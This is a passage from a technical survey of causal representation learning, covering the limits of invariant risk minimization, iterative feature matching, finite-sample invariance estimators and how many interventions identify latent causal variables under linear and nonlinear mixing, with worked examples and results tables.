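For instance, suppose there are two unstable features. In the first environment they have means $(1, 0)$ for a positive label and variance 1, and in the second they have means $(0, 1)$ and variance 2. The solution $v = (1, 2)$ gives a combined feature with mean 1 and variance 5 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 10 in the second, so the same classifier is optimal in both. In a third environment with means $(1, 1)$ and variance 1, the combined feature would have mean 3 and variance 5, so that classifier would no longer be optimal.

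Adding this feature to the stable ones gives a predictor more information about the label in every training environment, so its error is strictly lower than that of the best predictor based on stable features alone. IRM will therefore choose a solution that depends on unstable features. With fewer environments, the solution can use more unstable dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that uses $d_s + 1 - E$ of them, which is 91 when there are 100 unstable dimensions and ten environments. They also construct a solution that uses only unstable features and still outperforms the stable predictor in every environment where those features are informative enough.

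In the same theorem, Rosenfeld and colleagues also claim that with more than $d_s$ environments, and under what they call mild non-degeneracy conditions, every representation that satisfies the constraint ignores the unstable features. This looks too strong. Let one stable feature have mean $Y$ and variance 1 in both environments, and let one unstable feature have mean $3Y$ and variance 1 in the first environment, then mean $5Y$ and variance 2 in the second. Their sum has mean $4Y$ and variance 2 in the first environment, then mean $6Y$ and variance 3 in the second, so the ratio of mean to variance is $2Y$ in both. The sum therefore satisfies the constraint, and it predicts better than the stable feature in both environments, even though there are two environments and only one unstable dimension. The example doesn't depend on these exact values, since slightly different means and variances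 would only change the weights in the sum. The lower bound still holds, so IRM needs at least $d_s + 1$ environments, but that many may not be enough.

With nonlinear representations, counting environments does not settle the matter at all. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the mean of each training environment in the space of unstable features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's samples. Inside the balls, their representation outputs only the stable features. Outside, it outputs everything, and the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. In the simplest case, where all the unstable variances are 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

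$$\exp\!\big(-d_s \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon - 1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 unstable dimensions and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is less than one sample in ten trillion, and the IRM penalty is smaller still. No realistic data set could distinguish this predictor from the truly invariant one. But the samples from a new environment whose mean is far enough from the training means fall almost entirely outside the balls. If the unstable features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time, minus a small correction. This assumes that the training environments are similar enough for one ordinary classifier to do reasonably well in all of them.

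This result shows that the IRM objective permits such a strange representation, and that a small penalty in training is no evidence of good performance in a distant environment. It does not show that a neural network trained with the penalty would learn that representation.

### Iterative Feature Matching

IRM is designed to find features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. Chen and colleagues instead look for features whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every environment. This requires a stronger assumption about the stable features. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of the label's cause changes between environments while its effect on the label stays the same, so a method that matches these distributions would discard that cause. Where the stronger assumption holds, however, matching can succeed with far fewer environments.

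The model is the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, with linear mixing and more varied covariances. In environment $e$, the unstable features have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma^e = \bar\Sigma^e + G_e G_e^{\top},$$

where an adversary may choose $\bar\Sigma^e$, up to a bound on its size, and the entries of $G_e$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. This is a smoothed-covariance assumption: nature may be hostile, but random noise spoils any exact coincidence it tries to arrange. The stable features have one fixed mean and covariance given the label. The learner knows $r$, the number of stable dimensions, and has unlimited samples from each environment. The algorithm then works as follows.

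1. Divide the training environments into separate batches.
2. Using the first batch, find a projection that keeps as many dimensions as possible while making the covariances of the projected features, given the label, equal across the batch.
3. Apply the projection to the data, move on to a fresh batch, and repeat until only $r$ dimensions remain.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on those $r$ features.

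Keeping as many dimensions as possible prevents the projection from dropping stable features. These features match across all environments, so adding a dropped one back would give a larger projection that still matches.

Unstable features can survive a round if their changes cancel. Suppose two unstable features are uncorrelated, and from one environment to another the variance of the first rises by 1 while the variance of the second falls by 1. Their sum has the same variance in both environments, so the projection can keep it. With two environments, about half of the unstable dimensions can survive in such combinations. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability no projection onto $k$ unstable dimensions can match more than about $(d_s - k)/(k - 1)$ environments, up to logarithmic factors. A small batch of environments is therefore enough to eliminate half of the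 unstable dimensions.

Each round needs a fresh batch because the learner chose the surviving combinations to fit the old one. The random parts of the new covariances are independent of that choice, so the same probability argument applies again. Repeated halving takes $O(\log d_s)$ rounds, or about ten for 1,000 unstable dimensions. The main result is that $O(\log d_s)$ environments are enough, with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially in $d_s$. This count is based on a constant batch size, but in the underlying lemma the batch size also grows with $\log d_s$. A stricter total is therefore of order $(\log d_s)^2$, which is still far below $d_s$ when there are many unstable dimensions.

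Chen and colleagues also showed that their richer covariances do not make the problem easy for IRM. If $E \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent, there is a nonzero vector $u$ with $u^{\top}\Sigma^e u = u^{\top}\mu_e$ in every environment. The feature $u^{\top}Z_{\text{unstable}}$ then has a variance equal to its mean in each environment, so it passes the IRM constraint. The equations for $u$ are no longer linear in this model. Each one describes an ellipsoid through the origin, and the proof uses a theorem from topology that surfaces like these generally meet in an even number of points. Since they all meet at the origin, they must also meet at another point, which gives the nonzero $u$.

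The bound for ordinary training applies only to linear classifiers that are accurate enough in every training environment. Such a classifier is wrong at least half the time in test environments where the means of the unstable features have the opposite sign. The required accuracy is only slightly above one half when the stable features are weak compared with the noise. The theorem assumes $E \le d_s$, but the proof never uses this. Under this assumption, if the means are linearly independent, some combination of unstable features points towards the right label in every training environment, and ordinary training can exploit it.

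Chen and colleagues show in an appendix that two environments are enough under the same assumptions, so $\log d_s$ is not the minimum for the problem itself. Their method subtracts one environment's covariance matrix from the other's, using only examples with a positive label. The stable part cancels, and the remaining directions span all the unstable features. The learner projects those directions out and trains a classifier on the rest. They call this method "extremely brittle". With finite samples the stable part never cancels exactly, and if its true covariance differs slightly between environments, the method deletes the stable features as well. The logarithmic count applies to a particular algorithm that is more robust.

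Even Iterative Feature Matching has so far worked as designed only on data that resemble the model. In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues generated Gaussian data with three stable and 32 unstable dimensions, using three to 15 environments with 1,000 samples each. Ordinary training and IRM struggled with so few environments, as expected. Iterative Feature Matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments, also beating CORAL, an established method that matches means and covariances while training the classifier.

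The second experiment used images of handwritten digits, each with an extra row of 28 noisy pixels. In the 12 training environments, the noise had a mean that depended on the digit and a covariance that varied between environments. In the test environments, the noise was unrelated to the digit. The full algorithm does not work here because it chooses features without using the label, so it would not find the ones that distinguish digits. Chen and colleagues therefore borrowed one idea from it and applied CORAL at every layer of a neural network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for two three-layer networks.

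| Method | Layers of 128, 50 and 24 units | Layers of 24, 24 and 24 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| IRM | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| CORAL, last layer only | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| CORAL, separate environments for each layer | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| CORAL, all environments at every layer | 77.9 | 70.4 |

Matching at every layer helped most when the layers became narrower, which is consistent with the theory. Using fresh environments for each layer did not improve accuracy, although the proof depends on them. For every method, Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate and penalty strengths that gave the best test accuracy. A real learner has no data from the test environments, so the reported accuracies are probably higher than it could achieve.

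### Finite samples

The theorems above all assume unlimited data in each environment. The strongest finite-sample results are for an easier problem, in which the learner measures the candidate features directly and only has to choose among them. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, assume that some unknown subset of the $p$ observed variables predicts the label with the same linear coefficients in every environment. Their estimator minimises

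$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta^{\top}X)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0} \sum_e \Big|\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta^{\top}X)X_j\big]\Big|^2,$$

with sample averages in place of the expectations $\mathbb{E}_e$. The second term penalises any correlation between the prediction error and a variable that the predictor uses.

This is a stricter test than the IRM penalty, which measures only the error's correlation with the prediction as a whole. The misleading feature $W = (Z_2 - Z_1)/2$ passes the IRM test at $g = 1$ and $g = 2$. But at $g = 1$ the prediction error is $Z_1 + (U - V)/2$, which is correlated with $Z_1$, so the stricter test rejects it.

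A variable is spurious if it is correlated, on average over the environments, with the part of the label that the stable variables leave unexplained. The environment condition requires that, for every set of variables containing a spurious one, the best linear coefficients on that set differ between at least two environments. It sets no fixed number of environments, and two are often enough, however many spurious variables there are. In the opening example, with two positive values $g$ and $g'$, the condition fails only if $g = g'$ or $gg' = 1/2$. The second case is a coincidence. For example, at $g = 1$ and $g' = 1/2$, the coefficient on $Z_2$ alone is 2/3 in both environments, and its average error is 1, the same as that of $Z_1$. Fan and colleagues found the same kind of coincidence in an almost identical example.

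With $N$ samples per environment and $n = EN$ in total, the error in the estimated coefficients is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} + \frac{p}{N},$$

provided that $N$ is at least of order $p$, the stable coefficients are not too small and the environments differ enough. The first term is the usual error of least squares on the pooled data when no variable is spurious. When it dominates, the learner pays almost nothing for not knowing which variables are stable.

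The bound also contains a factor $\gamma$, which must be large when environments are too alike. For examples like the opening one, $\gamma$ must be of order $(g + g')^2/(g - g')^2$, as long as $gg'$ is not close to the coincidental value. This is 9 for $g = 1$ and $g' = 2$, but about 40,000 for $g = 1$ and $g' = 1.01$, so two nearly identical environments are almost useless in practice even though they satisfy the identification condition.

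Fan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two environments and 12 variables, including three true causes of the label and three spurious variables. The squared error of pooled least squares stayed at about 4 however much data they added, while their estimator's error fell to about 0.1 with 200 samples per environment. Of the methods they compared, which included IRM and invariant causal prediction, only theirs approached the true coefficients as the sample grew, even though they gave the other methods the best possible tuning. The exact search takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables $p$, so it is feasible for 12 variables but not for thousands of genes. An approximate version based on gradient descent handled 70 variables in simulations.

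Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, removed the assumption of linearity. One neural network predicts the label. For each environment, a second network is trained to predict the first one's errors from the same variables. If it can, the relation between those variables and the label in that environment differs from the one the first network learned, and the first network is penalized.

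The condition is that whenever adding a set of variables to the stable ones would bias the pooled regression, the average label given that set must differ between at least two environments. Gu and colleagues show that this condition is minimal, because if it fails, a second set of variables looks just as invariant as the true one. Two environments can again be enough.

Once $N$ is large enough, the prediction error is of order $N^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the smoothness of the hardest component of the true function divided by that component's number of inputs. A neural network would achieve the same rate if the stable variables were known from the start, and the rate does not depend on how complicated the spurious relations are. It can still be slow. For a component with three inputs and bounded second derivatives, $\alpha = 2/3$ and the error falls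 as $N^{-2/7}$, so halving it takes about 11 times as much data. The sample size at which the rate takes effect also depends on how much the environments differ.

Two environments can be enough, rather than $d_s + 1$, when the learner chooses among $p$ measured variables, because there are only $2^p$ candidate sets and a single pair of sufficiently different environments can rule out all the wrong ones. IRM has to search over a continuum of weighted combinations. The finite-sample results therefore do not carry over to latent variables. If the learner in the opening example measures $X_1 = Z_1 + Z_2$ and $X_2 = Z_1 - Z_2$, both measurements contain the unstable feature $Z_2$, and no subset of them is invariant. The learner would first have to recover $Z_1$ from the mixture, and any remaining trace of $Z_2$ would bring back some of the instability.

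## One intervention per latent variable in linear models, 2022 to 2024

In general, recovering latent variables from a linear mixture requires one intervention on each variable. Squires and colleagues proved this for models in which both the causal relations and the mixing are linear, given one observational data set and environments that each change a single latent variable. With a perfect intervention on each of the $d$ latent variables, unlimited data determine the latent causal graph and the variables, up to order and scale. With soft interventions, they determine only the transitive closure of the graph. With fewer than $d$ interventional environments, there are some models for which the data determine neither the graph nor the variables.

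For ten gene programmes, the laboratory would need eleven dishes, one untreated and ten each treated with a drug that acts on a different programme. If it could measure the programmes directly, it would still need nine single-variable experiments in the worst case, so having to recover the variables as well adds only one such experiment.

An earlier result by Liu and colleagues (2022) required $2d$ interventions. Squires and colleagues show that this result covers the linear model only if the latent graph has at most as many links as variables. The result requires an independent change for every variable and every link, but repeated perfect interventions on one variable supply at most two such changes.

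### How matrix ranks reveal the graph

The proof uses only covariance matrices, so it also covers Gaussian noise. Let $h_i$ be the vector of weights that computes $Z_i$ from the observed variables, so that $Z_i = h_i^{\top}X$. Let $\omega_i$ be the standard deviation of the noise term $\nu_i$. Subtracting the contributions of the parents and dividing by $\omega_i$ gives noise of unit variance:

$$\frac{\nu_i}{\omega_i} = m_i^{\top}X, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{\omega_i}\Big(h_i - \sum_{j \in \mathrm{pa}(i)} a_{ji}\,h_j\Big).$$

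The precision matrix $\Theta$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix of $X$, or its pseudoinverse if $p > d$. It is a sum with one term per latent variable, $\Theta = \sum_i m_i m_i^{\top}$. A single-node intervention on $Z_i$ changes only the term for $Z_i$, so the difference between the two environments is

$$\Theta_k - \Theta_0 = m_i' m_i'^{\top} - m_i m_i^{\top},$$

where $m_i'$ is the vector after the intervention.

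If $Z_i$ has no parents, $m_i$ and $m_i'$ are both multiples of $h_i$, so the difference has rank 1 (provided the intervention changed the variance) and its rows are all multiples of $h_i$. If $Z_i$ has parents, a perfect intervention removes their contribution from $m_i'$ but not from $m_i$, so the two vectors point in different directions and the difference has rank 2.

The algorithm works from the top of the graph downwards:

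1. Find an environment whose difference has rank 1. Its target has no parents, and the rows give the direction of $h_i$.
2. Project this direction out of all the other differences.
3. Find another environment whose projected difference has rank 1. All the parents of its target are now among the variables already found.
4. Put the directions found so far back one at a time. If the rank rises to 2 without a particular direction in the projection, that variable is an ancestor of the new target.
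5. Add the new direction to the projection and repeat until every variable has a place in the order.

This gives the transitive closure. With perfect interventions, the learner can then recover each $h_i$ up to scale, because $m_i'$ is a multiple of $h_i$.

Squires and colleagues give an example with two latent and two observed variables. With the labels swapped so that $Z_1$ is the cause, it reads

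$$Z_1 = \nu_1, \quad Z_2 = -Z_1 + \nu_2, \quad X_1 = 2Z_1 - 2Z_2, \quad X_2 = -Z_1 + 2Z_2.$$

Both noise terms have variance 1, and an intervention lowers the variance of $Z_1$ to $1/4$. The covariance matrices before and after are

$$\Sigma_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 20 & -16 \\ -16 & 13 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 8 & -7 \\ -7 & 25/4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Inverting and subtracting them gives

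$$\Theta_1 - \Theta_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 25/4 & 7 \\ 7 & 8 \end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} 13/4 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rank is 1, so the target has no parents. The rows are multiples of $(1,1)$, so the target is $X_1 + X_2$ up to scale, which is $Z_1$.

The next intervention is a perfect one on $Z_2$, which makes it independent of $Z_1$ and gives it variance $1/4$. The new precision matrix has rows $(2,3)$ and $(3,5)$. Its difference from $\Theta_0$ has rank 2, which falls to 1 after projecting out $(1,1)$, so $Z_1$ is a parent of the new target. Subtracting the term for $Z_1$, a matrix of ones, from the new precision matrix leaves rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. Both are multiples of $(1,2)$, which gives $Z_2$ up to scale, since $X_1 + 2X_2 = 2Z_2$. The same subtraction from $\Theta_0$ gives the noise term $\nu_2 = \tfrac32 X_1 + 2X_2 =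 Z_1 + Z_2$, so the causal effect of $Z_1$ on $Z_2$ is $-1$. For larger models, Squires and colleagues carry out these subtractions with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a matrix into triangular parts.

The learner does not need to know the intervention targets in advance. For two perfect interventions on the same variable, the difference between the precision matrices has rank 1, while for interventions on different variables the rank is generally higher. The observational data set is the one whose precision matrix has the lowest total rank of differences from the others.

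The ranks also provide a partial check on whether each drug acts on only one programme, because a single-node intervention cannot produce a rank above 2. With 2,500 samples, a test based on this distinguished one-target from two-target interventions well above chance. But a drug that acts on two programmes that have no parents also gives rank 2 and would pass the check.

### What soft interventions leave open

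After a soft intervention, $m_i'$ still contains contributions from the parents. The learner can recover the same order from the ranks as before, but cannot isolate $h_i$ or determine whether arrows that skip a generation exist.

Suppose stress ($Z_1$) drives arrest ($Z_2$), and both affect ribosome production ($Z_3$). Before a soft intervention on ribosome production, $Z_3 = 2Z_2 + Z_1 + \nu_3$, and afterwards $Z_3 = Z_2 + 3Z_1 + \nu_3'$. Define $W_2 = Z_2 - 2Z_1$ and $W_3 = Z_3 - 5Z_1$. Then

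$$W_3 = 2W_2 + \nu_3 \ \text{ before}, \qquad W_3 = W_2 + \nu_3' \ \text{ after}.$$

In this version, stress has no direct effect on ribosome production in any environment. The chain $Z_1 \to W_2 \to W_3$ fits all the data with a different mixing matrix. Both graphs have the same transitive closure.

Squires and colleagues require the intervention to do more than rescale $m_i$, but identifying even the transitive closure requires a slightly stronger condition. Suppose $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both cause $Z_3$, and the intervention on $Z_3$ changes only the weight of $Z_1$, leaving the weight of $Z_2$ at $a_2$. Then $Z_3 - a_2Z_2$ depends only on $Z_1$ in every environment, so a graph without the arrow from $Z_2$ also fits. Varici and colleagues avoid this problem with an assumption that, in linear models, requires the intervention to change the weight of every parent. A drug that weakened only one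 of several influences on a programme would violate this assumption.

### Why fewer interventions fail

With only the first intervention in the numerical example, the data cannot show whether the latent variables are linked. Let $W_2 = Z_1 + Z_2$, which is just $\nu_2$. Then

$$X_1 = 4Z_1 - 2W_2, \qquad X_2 = -3Z_1 + 2W_2,$$

with $Z_1$ and $W_2$ independent in both environments. This model reproduces $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ exactly. It works because no environment changes the mechanism of $Z_2$, so $Z_1 + Z_2$ is pure noise throughout.

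Squires and colleagues prove the lower bound in the same way for any $d$. They take a variable that has parents but no children, leave it without an intervention, and replace it with its own noise term. The resulting model fits every environment for any noise distribution, but its graph has a different transitive closure.

This is a worst-case result, which leaves open whether a better choice of targets could make fewer than $d$ interventions sufficient. Extending the paper's substitution shows that at most one intervention can be omitted. If no environment targets $Z_i$, and some other variable $Z_j$ is not downstream of it, then $Z_i$ can be replaced with $Z_i + cZ_j$ for any number $c$. The new variable has the same mechanism in every environment, arrows from $Z_j$ to the children of $Z_i$ can compensate for the change, and no cycle appears. The learner therefore cannot recover $Z_i$.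 Only a variable upstream of all the others could do without an intervention, and a graph has at most one such variable.

For two variables, this leaves the case in which the only intervention is on the effect. Squires and colleagues observe that the rank of 2 then reveals both the target and the arrow, but they report preliminary computational evidence that the parameters are not identifiable. The numerical example agrees with this. Using only the observational data and the intervention on $Z_2$, the learner looks for a cause whose variance is the same in both environments. If the cause is $xX_1 + yX_2$, this requires

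$$15x^2 - 26xy + 11y^2 = (x-y)(15x-11y) = 0.$$

Up to scale, the two solutions for the cause are the true one, $X_1 + X_2$, and $11X_1 + 15X_2$, which equals $7Z_1 + 8Z_2$. Each has a matching effect variable that is uncorrelated with it after the intervention, so with Gaussian noise both models fit perfectly. Non-Gaussian noise removes the ambiguity, because the intervention makes the two latent variables independent and independent component analysis then recovers the columns of $B$.

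Even with too few interventions, the learner may recover some of the variables. In the example, the intervention on the cause was enough to recover $Z_1$, but not $Z_2$. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to groups of variables and nonlinear mixing. If the group of intervened variables includes all of its members' parents, and the environments change these variables in sufficiently varied ways, the learner can recover the group unmixed with variables outside it, though variables within the group may remain mixed with one another. The theorem allows soft and multi-node interventions, but it requires at least as many interventional environments as variables in the group.

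The lower bound of $d$ applies only when each environment changes one latent variable, and Lee and colleagues later avoided it with multi-node interventions.

### Nonlinear causal relations and finite data

Varici and colleagues kept the mixing linear but allowed any causal relations among the latent variables, as long as the densities are smooth and positive everywhere. Covariances are not enough in this setting, so they use the score function, the gradient of the log-density. For Gaussian data with mean zero, the score at $x$ is $-\Theta x$, so comparing scores amounts to comparing precision matrices. In general, the difference between the scores of two environments depends on $x$ in a more complicated way, but with linear mixing it is always a linear combination of the vectors $h_j$ for the target and its parents.

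The algorithm works up from the bottom of the graph. The score differences from all $d$ environments span $d$ dimensions. Leaving one environment out reduces this to $d-1$ only if its target has no children, so the algorithm can find such a target, set it aside and repeat. One perfect intervention per variable is again enough for recovery up to order and scale. Soft interventions generally give recovery up to ancestors, as in the linear case. But if the causal relations are sufficiently nonlinear, soft interventions reveal the exact graph, and each recovered variable can be mixed only with its surrounding parents. Rewritings like the one in the ribosome example depend on linear effects cancelling exactly.

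To judge each matrix's rank from finite samples, Squires and colleagues divide its largest squared singular value by the sum of all its squared singular values. At each step they choose the environment with the highest ratio. To decide which variables are ancestors, they treat a matrix as having rank 1 if the ratio is at least 0.99. Raising this threshold produces more arrows.

Squires and colleagues tested this on random models with five latent and ten observed variables, using 500 models at each sample size from 2,500 to 250,000. Each pair of latent variables had a 75% chance of being linked. As the sample grew, the median errors in the estimated mixing and causal weights fell, and the method identified all five intervention targets correctly in a larger share of the models. These strong interventions removed all incoming effects and raised the noise variance from between 2 and 4 to between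 6 and 8. The researchers used one million to 100 million samples for simulations with weaker effects, which were based on lung-cancer cell data.

The table gives the average number of wrong arrows that Varici and colleagues report for their own method, with five latent variables, 100 observed variables and one intervention per latent variable. The true graphs have about five arrows on average. For soft interventions in linear models, they compare the transitive closures of the estimated and true graphs.

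| Samples per environment | Linear, perfect | Linear, soft | Quadratic, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.61 | 2.09 | 7.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 1.70 | 6.64 |
| 50,000 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 6.28 |

In the linear model with perfect interventions, the latent variables were easier to recover than the graph. At 5,000 samples, their relative error was about 2%, but the estimated graph still had one or two wrong arrows.

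In the quadratic model, the estimated graph had more errors than a graph with no arrows, which would have about five. The identifiability theorem covers this model, and the method made only about 0.1 errors when given the exact scores, so the difficulty was in estimating them. In the linear Gaussian model, the learner only has to estimate a precision matrix. In the quadratic model, a neural network had to learn the whole score function, and ten times as much data barely helped.

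### More latent than observed variables

All of these results require at least as many observed variables as latent ones. This is rarely a problem with thousands of genes, but it could be with a handful of sensors. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) removes this requirement when the model is linear and the noise is non-Gaussian. One perfect intervention per latent variable is still sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, for any numbers of latent and observed variables, provided there are at least two of each. The result assumes that the parameters take no special values and that each intervention also changes the distribution of the target's noise.

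Cumulants are summaries of a distribution that start with the mean and the covariance. The third measures skewness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian. Let $c_i$ be the $i$-th column of $B(I-A^{\top})^{-1}$, which gives the total effect of the noise term $\nu_i$ on every observed variable. The cumulant of order $r$ is then

$$\kappa_r(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \kappa_r(\nu_i)\; c_i \otimes \cdots \otimes c_i,$$

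with $r$ copies of $c_i$ in each product. For $r = 2$ this is the covariance matrix, and the rotation problem makes the columns ambiguous. For a high enough order the decomposition is unique up to the order and scale of the columns, even when $d > p$. Gaussian noise has no nonzero cumulants above the second, so it gives the learner nothing to decompose.

The learner decomposes the cumulants in each environment and compares the columns. A perfect intervention on $Z_i$ only rescales its own column. It changes the direction of the columns of its ancestors, whose effects no longer pass through $Z_i$, and leaves the rest alone. This reveals the target and its ancestors. After the learner has matched the columns and corrected their scales, the change in an ancestor's column is

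$$c_j^{(0)} - c_j^{(k)} = (\text{total effect of } Z_j \text{ on } Z_i)\; c_i^{(0)}.$$

In the numerical example, the column for $Z_1$ is $(4,-3)$ in the observational data and $(2,-1)$ after the intervention on $Z_2$. The difference, $(2,-2)$, is the column for $Z_2$, $(-2,2)$, multiplied by the causal effect of $Z_1$ on $Z_2$, which is therefore $-1$. Once the learner has all the total effects, it can solve for the direct effects and then for $B$.

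Non-Gaussian noise is essential when there are more latent variables than observed ones ($d > p$). Leyes Carreno and colleagues show that with three latent variables and two observed ones, a family of models can fit the covariance matrices, even if the latent variables are unlinked. Their theorem identifies the graph and the mixing matrix, so a laboratory could learn how the programmes influence one another. It could not calculate how active each programme is in a given cell, because two measurements cannot determine three unknowns, even with $B$ known exactly.

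Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that no number of soft interventions identifies all the parameters, even with non-Gaussian noise, but soft interventions can sometimes narrow down the graph. Eight graphs on four variables share the transitive closure in which every pair is ordered. If the true graph is one of a particular six, one soft intervention per variable rules out the other two, but if it is one of those two, all eight remain possible. Repeating a soft intervention on the same variable can also help. In the ribosome example, a second soft intervention on $Z_3$ would usually rule out the chain, which would remain possible only if the same substitution cancelled the direct arrow for three different pairs of weights.

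Leyes Carreno and colleagues tested their algorithms with five observed and two to seven latent variables, on 500 random models for each number of latent variables. They mention no sample size, so they apparently used exact cumulants as inputs. The general algorithm always found the correct graph with up to five latent variables, but its median graph error was 3.6 with six and 4.1 with seven. Much of the parameter error came from the numerical decomposition. Computation is another limit, because for each environment the algorithm tries every column order and sign combination, which is 645,120 possibilities with seven latent variables. The theorem can also require cumulants of very high order. For $d$ latent variables, order $3(d-1)$ is always sufficient, which is 18 for seven, although the experiments used only orders 3 and 4.

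## Nonlinear mixing: none, one or two interventions per variable, 2022 to 2025

When the mixing function is nonlinear, the covariance matrices of the observed variables no longer determine the latent causal graph. Some researchers restrict the mixing function $f$ enough to recover the latent variables from the data up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), which reduces the problem to the linear case. Others leave $f$ almost free and compare how probable the same observation is in different environments. They need from zero to two interventions per variable, depending on what else they assume.

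### No interventions

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, use a single data set. They assume that $f$ is piecewise affine, like the function a ReLU neural network computes. They also assume that the latent variables follow a Gaussian mixture, so each cell belongs to one of several hidden groups and the programmes are jointly Gaussian within each group. The learner does not know the groups or how many there are.

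If $f$ is also continuous and never maps two latent states to the same observation, the data determine $f$ and the distribution of $Z$ up to an affine map. In some small region of the data, the true mixing function and any rival are both affine, so the density there is that of an affinely transformed Gaussian mixture. Such a density is so smooth that its values in one small region determine it everywhere, so the true and rival mixtures must be affine images of each other. This fails if $f$ folds the latent space, as $f(z) = |z|$ does. With this $f$, equally large groups centred at $-2$, $-1$ and $3$ give the same data as groups centred at $-2$, $1$ and $3$, although no affine map turns one set of centres into the other.

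An affine map can still mix all the latent variables. To separate them, Kivva and colleagues assume that the variables are independent within each group, and that there are two groups between which each variable's variance changes by a different factor. The group then serves as the auxiliary signal in the theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues, but it is unobserved. If the variables are independent within each group, however, stress cannot drive arrest among cells of the same group, so this stronger result covers little of the causal problem.

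### One do-intervention per variable

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that $f$ is a polynomial, which also reduces the ambiguity to an affine map. Suppose three measurements are quadratic functions of one latent variable $z$, and also quadratic functions of $\hat z$, the latent variable in a rival model. If the coefficients have full rank, both $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ must be polynomials in $z$ of degree at most two. If $\hat z$ had degree two, $\hat z^2$ would have degree four, so $\hat z$ must be affine in $z$. The general proof needs at least as many observed variables as the polynomial has terms, which is 286 for a cubic function of ten latent variables.

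One do-intervention per variable then removes the affine map. In the environment that fixes $Z_i$, the learner looks for a linear combination of the recovered variables that is constant. The other latent variables still vary in every direction, so this combination must give them zero weight and therefore equals $Z_i$ up to scale and shift. This argument needs no assumption about the causal graph or the shape of the distribution.

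The argument relies only on the support, the set of values that the latent variables can take, and it extends to other interventions. Suppose stress and arrest each range from 0 to 1 and every combination occurs, even if some are rare, so their joint support is a square. If an alternative model replaces arrest with $W_2 = Z_2 - cZ_1$, the range of $W_2$ is 0 to 1 when stress is 0, but $-c$ to $1-c$ when stress is 1. The support is then a slanted parallelogram, so a learner that requires a rectangular support can reject this model. A perfect intervention makes the target's range independent of its ancestors, and some soft interventions do too. This separates the target from its ancestors, although the other variables may remain mixed with one another.

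Ahuja and colleagues prove that no interventions are needed if every pair of latent variables has rectangular, bounded support in the observational data. This condition is strong, and would fail if, for example, highly stressed cells never had low arrest. In simulations with six or ten latent variables and no interventions, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was at least 0.91 when the latent variables were independent and uniform, and 0.59 to 0.73 for causal models that did not satisfy the condition. With one do-intervention per variable, the average correlation was at least 0.95 in every setting, including cubic mixing of ten latent variables into 200 observed variables, which are too few for the theorem to apply.

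With a more general mixing function, one do-intervention on $Z_i$ is not enough to identify it. The intervention holds $Z_i$ constant on one slice of the latent space, and a nonlinear encoder can satisfy that constraint while still blending variables elsewhere. Do-interventions at different values constrain more slices, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that sufficiently many of them identify $Z_i$ approximately, up to an invertible function. In an experiment with images of two balls, whose coordinates followed a linear causal model, the average correlation rose from 0.43 with one intervention per coordinate to 0.74 with three and 0.84 with five. Using nine did not improve it further.

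### One perfect intervention with Gaussian latent variables

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible mixing function $f$ but requires the latent variables to follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. Observational data plus one perfect intervention per variable identify the graph exactly and the variables up to order and scale. This is the same guarantee as for linear mixing, and the learner still does not need to know which variable each intervention targets.

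The proof compares the densities of the same observation $x$ in two environments. As with an auxiliary signal, the volume change caused by the mixing function cancels. If the interventions do not shift any means, then with $z = f^{-1}(x)$,

$$\log \frac{p^{(k)}(x)}{p^{(0)}(x)} = c_k - \tfrac12\, z^{\top}\big(\Theta_k - \Theta_0\big)z,$$

where $\Theta_k$ is the precision matrix of the latent variables in environment $k$ and $c_k$ is a constant. As with linear mixing, the difference $\Theta_k - \Theta_0$ has rank 1 if the target has no parents and at most rank 2 otherwise.

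For example, suppose stress has no parents and an intervention lowers its variance from 1 to 1/4. The log-ratio is then $\log 2 - \tfrac32 Z_1^2$. The learner can estimate this ratio from the two dishes and recover the absolute value of each cell's stress level, up to scale, without knowing $f$. The full proof works through the graph in causal order and shows that any other set of latent variables that fits the data is a linear function of the true ones. The remaining problem is linear, and the method of Squires and colleagues can solve it.

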